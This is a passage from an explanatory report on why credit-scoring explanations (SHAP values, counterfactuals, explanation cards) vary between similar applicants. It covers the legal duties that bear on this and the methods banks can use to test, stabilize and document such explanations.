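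One can calculate how false the letters would have to be. Let $J$ be the difference between two applicants' true contributions for savings, by whatever method the bank has chosen, and let $d$ be the distance between their data. Suppose a regulator allowed the reported contributions to change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The reports could then differ by at most $Ld$, and errors in the two letters would have to account for the rest of $J$. At least one letter would be wrong by at least

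$$\frac{J - Ld}{2}.$$

For Maria and Jonas, $J$ is 8 points and $d$ is 0.01, with amounts in thousands of euros. If $L$ were 2, the highest ratio in the linear example, at least one letter would be wrong by 3.99 points or more. An error that large could easily move savings up or down the list of reasons, or off it.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues derive both robustness and fidelity from truthfulness, but on this scorecard the bank cannot satisfy both if robustness means a strict limit like $L$. Their exception for good reasons avoids the conflict, but the robustness requirement then adds little to the fidelity requirement. If the model treats two people alike throughout, an accurate method will give them nearly the same numbers anyway, and if it treats them differently, the exception applies.

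They acknowledge that in practice some desirable properties will take priority over others. *From Abstract Desiderata to Concrete Tasks* (2026) criticizes the literature more broadly, finding that surveys list the properties of good explanations without modelling how they depend on each other or when an explanation can have all of them. A lawyer who turns such a list into duties may find that nobody can fulfil them all at once.

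The objection is weaker when the jump is small. People often simplify explanations, and Cardiff University's other example, the ideal gas law, ignores the size of molecules but still explains how gases behave. If reaching €3,005 added only 0.05 points, a bank could describe the effect of savings as gradual without misleading anyone, but it could not do so when the jump is 8 points.

### Whether the model is at fault

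If accurate letters show that €5 can change a score by 8 points, Maria's real complaint is about the scorecard. Fresz and colleagues likewise see explanations in product safety as a way to find faults in the model. Engineers looking for faults can use explanation methods that lack consistency and continuity, because they can run them many times and only need to find the fault. They need continuity only if they draw general conclusions about the model from single explanations.

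A jump is not unlawful in itself, and lawmakers use age and income limits too. But one can ask the bank why it drew the line at €3,005. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which shows that it was lawful and fair. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed also separated descriptive from normative explainability. "You had less than €3,005 in savings" explains Maria's points but does not show that the line is lawful and fair.

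*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that explanations should include a legal rationale, connecting the facts of the case with the relevant law and contract terms through an argument that the borrower and a supervisor can follow. The paper compares the bank to a judge, who may follow an expert's opinion but cannot give that opinion as the only reason for a decision. On this view, the bank could not simply cite the scorecard but would have to explain why savings matter for this loan, and perhaps why they matter so much more at €3,005 than at €3,000.

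Engelfriet (2025) is more pessimistic in *An Uninterpretable Right*. Legal explanations presuppose causes that people can understand and norms that justify the result. Engelfriet argues that most modern machine-learning models cannot meaningfully offer either, and that counterfactuals do not close the gap between statistical inference and legitimacy. Engelfriet proposes a four-part framework, the "legitimacy bridge", for judging whether an explanation is legally adequate. Engelfriet thinks explanations can help with audits but cannot be the legal foundation of accountability. *Lost in Translation* (2024) similarly considers explainable AI an insufficient and even risky safeguard, because automated decisions differ too much from human ones.

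If Engelfriet is right, making explanations more stable would not help much. The bank could tell every applicant, in the same words, that people with low savings default more often, and this would still not establish that it may refuse Maria for that reason. But the gap between a statistical reason and a legitimate one seems narrower in lending than in, say, criminal justice. Lenders may refuse people who are unlikely to repay, so a sound statistical reason can be part of a legitimate one. The CJEU also requires banks to explain the procedure they applied, which they can do without proving that the procedure was wise.

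Other rules may apply to the model itself. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate. Savings probably count as such information, but the rule would be hard to apply to the shape of the scorecard. Article 15 of the AI Act looks more promising once it applies, because a system whose scores move by 8 points when a clerk mistypes ten euros may not be robust enough against errors, regardless of what the letters contain.

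Bordt and colleagues conclude that lawmakers who want to leave companies no discretion over explanations would have to require interpretable models instead of black-box ones. Maria and Jonas would still not get similar reasons, because the bank's scorecard is about as interpretable as a model can be and its scores still jump at €3,005. To prevent such jumps, lawmakers would have to limit how many points an applicant can lose over a small difference, or make banks justify the steepest steps in their models.

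## How organizations test, stabilize and document explanations

Maria's bank can make its explanations more stable without waiting for lawmakers. The options range from keeping better records to replacing the scoring model. Some remove a cause of instability, while others only make the instability harder to notice.

| Measure | What it mainly secures | Main cost | Does it hide or remove instability? |
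|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the explanation and the material behind it | Record consistency | Keeping old software usable | Neither, but others can investigate it |
| Fixing the random seed | Rerun reproducibility | Almost none | Hides it |
| Calculating attributions exactly | Rerun reproducibility | Computing time | Removes sampling error |
| Grouping correlated inputs | Retraining stability, some input stability | Less specific reasons | Removes arbitrary swaps, but can hide real changes |
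| Averaging over several models | Retraining stability | Training and running many models | Removes some of it if the average also makes the decision |
| Using a smooth additive model | Input stability of the contributions | Possibly some accuracy | Removes jumps, but not near-ties |

### Saving the original explanation

When the bank refuses Maria, it can save the letter and everything needed to reproduce it: her data as the model received them, the versions of the model and the explanation software, the baseline, the random seed and the contributions. Saving the letter alone would give the bank record consistency, but an examiner can use the other records to check whether the letter was right, even if the bank has since retrained its model.

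Storage is cheap, but the bank has to keep old software working for years. If the baseline consists of 50 real customers, the bank can't recreate it from a note that it used "a random sample of 50", and it may one day have to delete some of those customers' data. Using a single invented applicant as the baseline avoids both problems.

### Random seeds and exact calculations

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws. Suppose savings comes out as Maria's main reason in 60% of the bank's software runs and income in 40%, and an exact calculation would put savings first. If the bank fixes a seed that happens to give income, every rerun will repeat the same wrong result. A bank could also try several seeds and keep the one with the most convenient reasons. It should therefore set the seed by a rule before it sees any results, and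 check how much the reasons vary with other seeds.

An exact calculation removes the sampling error. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes one developed at the bank Wells Fargo. It compares the refused applicant with one reference applicant whom the model would accept, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the inputs. This requires running the model on every mixture of the two applicants' data, which takes 1,024 runs for 10 inputs and about a million for 20. The researchers still consider a million runs manageable.

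The bank must still choose the reference applicant. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use someone with very good values on every input, and they suggest that medians might be more reasonable. The nearest acceptable applicant would be more helpful to Maria, but this reference differs from person to person and can change completely when her data change slightly, so a fixed reference is better for input stability.

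### Grouping correlated inputs

Nair and colleagues also show how grouping can separate reasons that were almost tied. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with 10 inputs and trained a neural network to predict default. For one refused applicant, they calculated what share of the gap to the reference applicant came from each input:

| Separate inputs | Share | Grouped inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
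| Accounts 30 days late | 31.3% | Late payments | 75.7% |
| Amount past due | 28.9% | | |
| Accounts 60 days late | 16.6% | | |
| Length of credit history | 26.5% | Length of credit history | 30.2% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because other inputs lowered the predicted risk. A small change in the application could easily have reordered the separate inputs, but it would have been unlikely to move credit history above late payments as a group, and "late payments" is still specific enough to be useful.

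The researchers calculated the group's contribution jointly instead of adding up separate contributions. Calculating separate contributions requires the software to run the model on people who cannot exist, such as someone with two accounts 60 days late but none 30 days late, and the model's output for such people may be meaningless.

The bank should decide how to group its inputs before it writes any letters, so that it cannot use the groups to hide an awkward reason. Caraker and colleagues suggest looking for groups among inputs whose correlation exceeds 0.5. They also offer wording for model documentation that gives the group's total contribution and explains that the ranking of inputs within the group changes when the bank retrains the model.

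### Averaging over several models

To find out which inputs need averaging, Caraker and colleagues first train five models that differ only by chance. For each pair of correlated inputs, they divide the average gap in importance by its standard error. With $\bar{D}$ for the average gap, $s$ for its standard deviation across models and $M$ for the number of models, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}.$$

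If $Z$ is below 1.96, they recommend averaging the explanations of at least 25 models. In the German Credit data, this reduced how often job type and telephone ownership swapped places from 40% to zero. It worked less well on Taiwanese credit card data, where the bill amounts for two consecutive months had a correlation of 0.946 and still swapped places 16% of the time.

A pair that passes this test can still reverse order in a single retrained model. Under the researchers' formula, the chance of reversal is about $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, which is 19% with five models and $Z = 1.96$. The test shows whether the average order is clear, so a lender that keeps using one model should look at the chance of reversal instead.

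Caraker and colleagues report that, in their simulated loan applications, averaging across models made the main reason completely stable, with income inputs tied in 12.3% of cases. But they trained only 25 models, so there was apparently just one average and no second one to compare it with. For the averaged reasons to reflect its decisions faithfully, the bank would also have to base those decisions on the average score.

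### Constraining the model

A bank can require its model to be monotonic so that, for example, more savings never lower the score. In the Wells Fargo simulation, a neural network with this constraint on six of its 10 inputs performed slightly better on new data than one without it. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid, was 0.797, compared with 0.787. The data were simulated to match what credit experts expect, so the constrained model might do less well on real data.

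Monotonicity stabilizes the direction of a reason. If Maria has less in savings than the reference applicant, an exact Shapley calculation can never count her savings in her favour. But monotonicity does not prevent jumps in the score. The bank's scorecard is monotonic in savings and still adds 8 points at €3,005. Nair and colleagues argue that no lender can justify such jumps to applicants, because two applicants on either side of one get different scores however close together they are. They criticize both tree-based models and the scorecards that lenders have used for decades on these grounds, though they concede that the jumps may be small in models with many trees.

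A smooth additive model does better. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so the contribution of savings depends only on savings. If none of the curves is steeper than $L$ points per unit, then

$$\lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert \le L\,\lVert x' - x \rVert$$

for any two applicants, which means that the ratio proposed by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola can never exceed $L$. The bank could read this limit off the curves without testing a single applicant. Since the model itself no longer jumps, the explanations can be both stable and accurate. Near-ties remain, because the original linear model is of exactly this kind and still gave Maria and Jonas different main reasons.

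The loss of accuracy varies. *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, a chapter of an online textbook on credit models, estimates that scorecards and other simple models typically have an AUC 0.01 to 0.03 lower than a well-tuned XGBoost model. According to the chapter, this loss is worthwhile for small numbers of high-stakes loans, but often not for mass-market credit. A new model would also change who gets a loan, so a bank should not adopt one only to improve the explanations in its letters.

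### A stability test

Before choosing among these measures, the bank should find out how unstable its explanations are and why. It could proceed as follows:

1. Run the software several times on unchanged applications. If the reasons differ, deal with the random sampling first, since it would otherwise contaminate everything that follows.
2. Create slightly different versions of each application. The changes should be ones that happen in real life, such as €10 more in savings, another month at the same address or a typing error. Inputs that depend on each other, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, have to change together.
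3. Keep the versions for which the decision stays the same. Those that turn a refusal into an approval raise a question about the model, so the bank should count them separately.
4. Produce the reasons again, using the same groups, ranking and cutoff as for real letters.
5. Count how often the reported list changes. A new order matters less than a new reason, and a list with nothing in common with the old one matters most.
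6. Look for places where the changes cluster, and examine what the model does there.

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 refused applications and the list of reasons changes for 120 of them. This 12% rate does not show why the lists changed. In 90 cases, two reasons were nearly tied, and the bank could name both. In 25, the applicant's savings were close to €3,005. Those letters are correct, but the bank has to decide whether it can defend the jump in its scorecard. The other five have no obvious cause and may come from a software error.

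Stability tests can mislead when they change inputs in unrealistic ways. In *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, exact SHAP values for a Taiwanese credit card customer reach a ratio of about 26 between the change in the explanation and the change in the input. The chapter recommends staying below 5, but that limit is for inputs on a common scale, and the code adds random noise of around 0.01 to the raw data. This can turn an age of 34 into 33.99, although the data record ages only in whole years. If the model has a boundary at 34, the explanation jumps across that tiny difference. Dividing the same jump by a full year would make the ratio about a hundred times smaller.

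The chapter's measure of faithfulness is even further off, at about 73 million against a target of 0.01, apparently because the code multiplies SHAP values by amounts of money. A bank can catch such mistakes by first trying its test on a linear model, for which it knows the right answers.

The bank also needs a separate test of whether the reasons are true, since false reasons can be perfectly stable.

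### Explanation cards

The bank can also tell Maria the limits of its explanation. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which state these limits alongside the explanation in words the recipient can understand. The bank has to work out the limits, since Maria cannot see the model.

Their example for a loan uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card tells an applicant that the system refused the loan because of missing savings, and suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. It then adds three kinds of information:

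- The advice remains valid with more than 100 Deutschmarks, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other circumstances, such as a new job or more dependants, may lead to another refusal.
- Similar applicants, whom the card defines by age, savings and the lack of a checking account, get the same advice.

A decision tree makes these limits easy to calculate. Each path through the tree is a series of conditions, which together form a box. Let $B^+$ be the approval box that contains the suggested data $x_C$, and $B^-$ the refusal box that contains the applicant's real data $x_0$. The suggested change works for everyone in

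$$R = B^- \cap \{x : x + (x_C - x_0) \in B^+\}.$$

Suppose Maria's bank used a decision tree to refuse anyone with less than €10,000 in savings and approve everyone else who earns at least €36,000. The bank advises Maria to save another €8,000, which would bring her savings to €11,000. On her card, the bank could promise to approve her with any savings of at least €10,000, as long as she earns at least €36,000. It could add that saving another €8,000 would work for everyone who has between €2,000 and €10,000 in savings and earns at least €36,000. That includes Jonas, so he could get the same card.

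Cards can also reveal odd behavior in a model. In another example by Günther and colleagues, a decision tree predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The suggested change is a master's degree and 32 hours, but the card guarantees the new prediction only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's, so the guarantee does not cover someone who goes on to earn a doctorate.

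Günther and colleagues prove that these ranges make a counterfactual informative about other people's scores, even if Maria knows only that the model is continuous. A plain counterfactual is not informative in this way because it covers a single point, and a random sample of other applicants will almost certainly include nobody at that point. The ranges form a box with some volume, however small, so sampled applicants may fall inside it, and Maria knows from the card that the bank would not refuse them.

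Adding that even more savings would also lead to approval is not enough, because this covers only people who match the suggested applicant in everything except savings, and a random sample will miss them too. A promise that the model is monotonic in every input would be enough, because it covers everyone at least as well placed as the suggested applicant in every respect.

A tiny box also counts as informative, although it would be useless to Maria. The card shows her how big it is.

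The card for SHAP is more technical. Günther and colleagues designed it for a doctor who wants to check a model's prediction of heart disease. It takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and plots their SHAP values for age against their ages. Since rising dots do not always mean that the predicted risk rises with age, the card also shows what happens to each neighbour's prediction if only age changes. For neighbour $i$ with data $x_i$, a curve starts at that person's dot and follows the change in the model's output:

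$$c_i(a) = f(a, \text{other data of } i) - f(x_i) + \phi_{\text{age}}(x_i).$$

Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves at every age. If the band between them is narrow and follows the dots, the doctor can read the plot as the effect of age. If it is wide, the doctor should not read the plot that way, because age affects similar patients' predictions in ways the dots do not show. In the example where SHAP values rose while the patient's predicted risk fell, the card's band is very wide.

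The researchers connect this to additive models. Suppose that, within the region, each SHAP value has an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$ among people with the same value of its own input. Then an additive model can reproduce the original model with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the error is at most 0.01.

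The limits on the loan card are exact for the decision tree, but most lenders' models do not have such simple boxes. The band on the SHAP card works for any model, but the software measures it on only 50 people, so another similar patient might fall outside it.

Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so they cannot yet say whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. They cite an earlier experiment in which laypeople found counterfactuals with ranges easier to understand. An organization could produce the cards automatically from text templates, though each explanation method and group of recipients needs its own design.

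### Model risk guidance and technical standards

SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on managing model risk, was the obvious place for US banks to look for a rule on stable explanations. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators issued the same text, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one way to check whether a model's design is sound. It does not call for consistent explanations, and it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Under that definition, a misleading letter to Maria would matter mainly because it could lead to a lawsuit or a penalty. A bank could reasonably treat its SHAP software as a model, since the guidance's definition of a model covers complex methods that use statistical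 theories to turn data into estimates. The bank would then validate the software before first use and monitor it afterwards.

The Federal Reserve states that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law, for example by sending inaccurate adverse action notices. The guidance does not cover generative AI, so it offers little help to a bank that uses a language model to write the reasons in those notices.

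In its 2026 bulletin *Model Risk Management*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rescinded its handbook on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. Under the handbook, examiners were to assess whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The regulators plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

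The OCC (2026) has published a framework for evaluating banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework includes components on testing, documentation and auditability. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

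Other countries' guidance is not much more specific. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that most only imply a need for explainability. The researchers list sensitivity to small input changes among the limitations of explanation methods. They also cite international guidance for insurance supervisors, which suggests that insurers consider simpler models if the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

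The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI. Its four principles of explainable AI, published in 2021, are that a system should give reasons, that recipients should be able to understand them, that they should be accurate, and that the system should operate only within its limits. The principles do not include giving similar explanations for similar cases. Terminology also varies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how, and they point out that NIST uses the two terms the other way around.

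International standards from ISO and IEC are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organization manages its AI systems and sets no limit on how much explanations may vary. Following an ISO standard creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard. A bank that wants a binding rule sooner can contractually require its software supplier to run a stability test on every new version and hand over the results.
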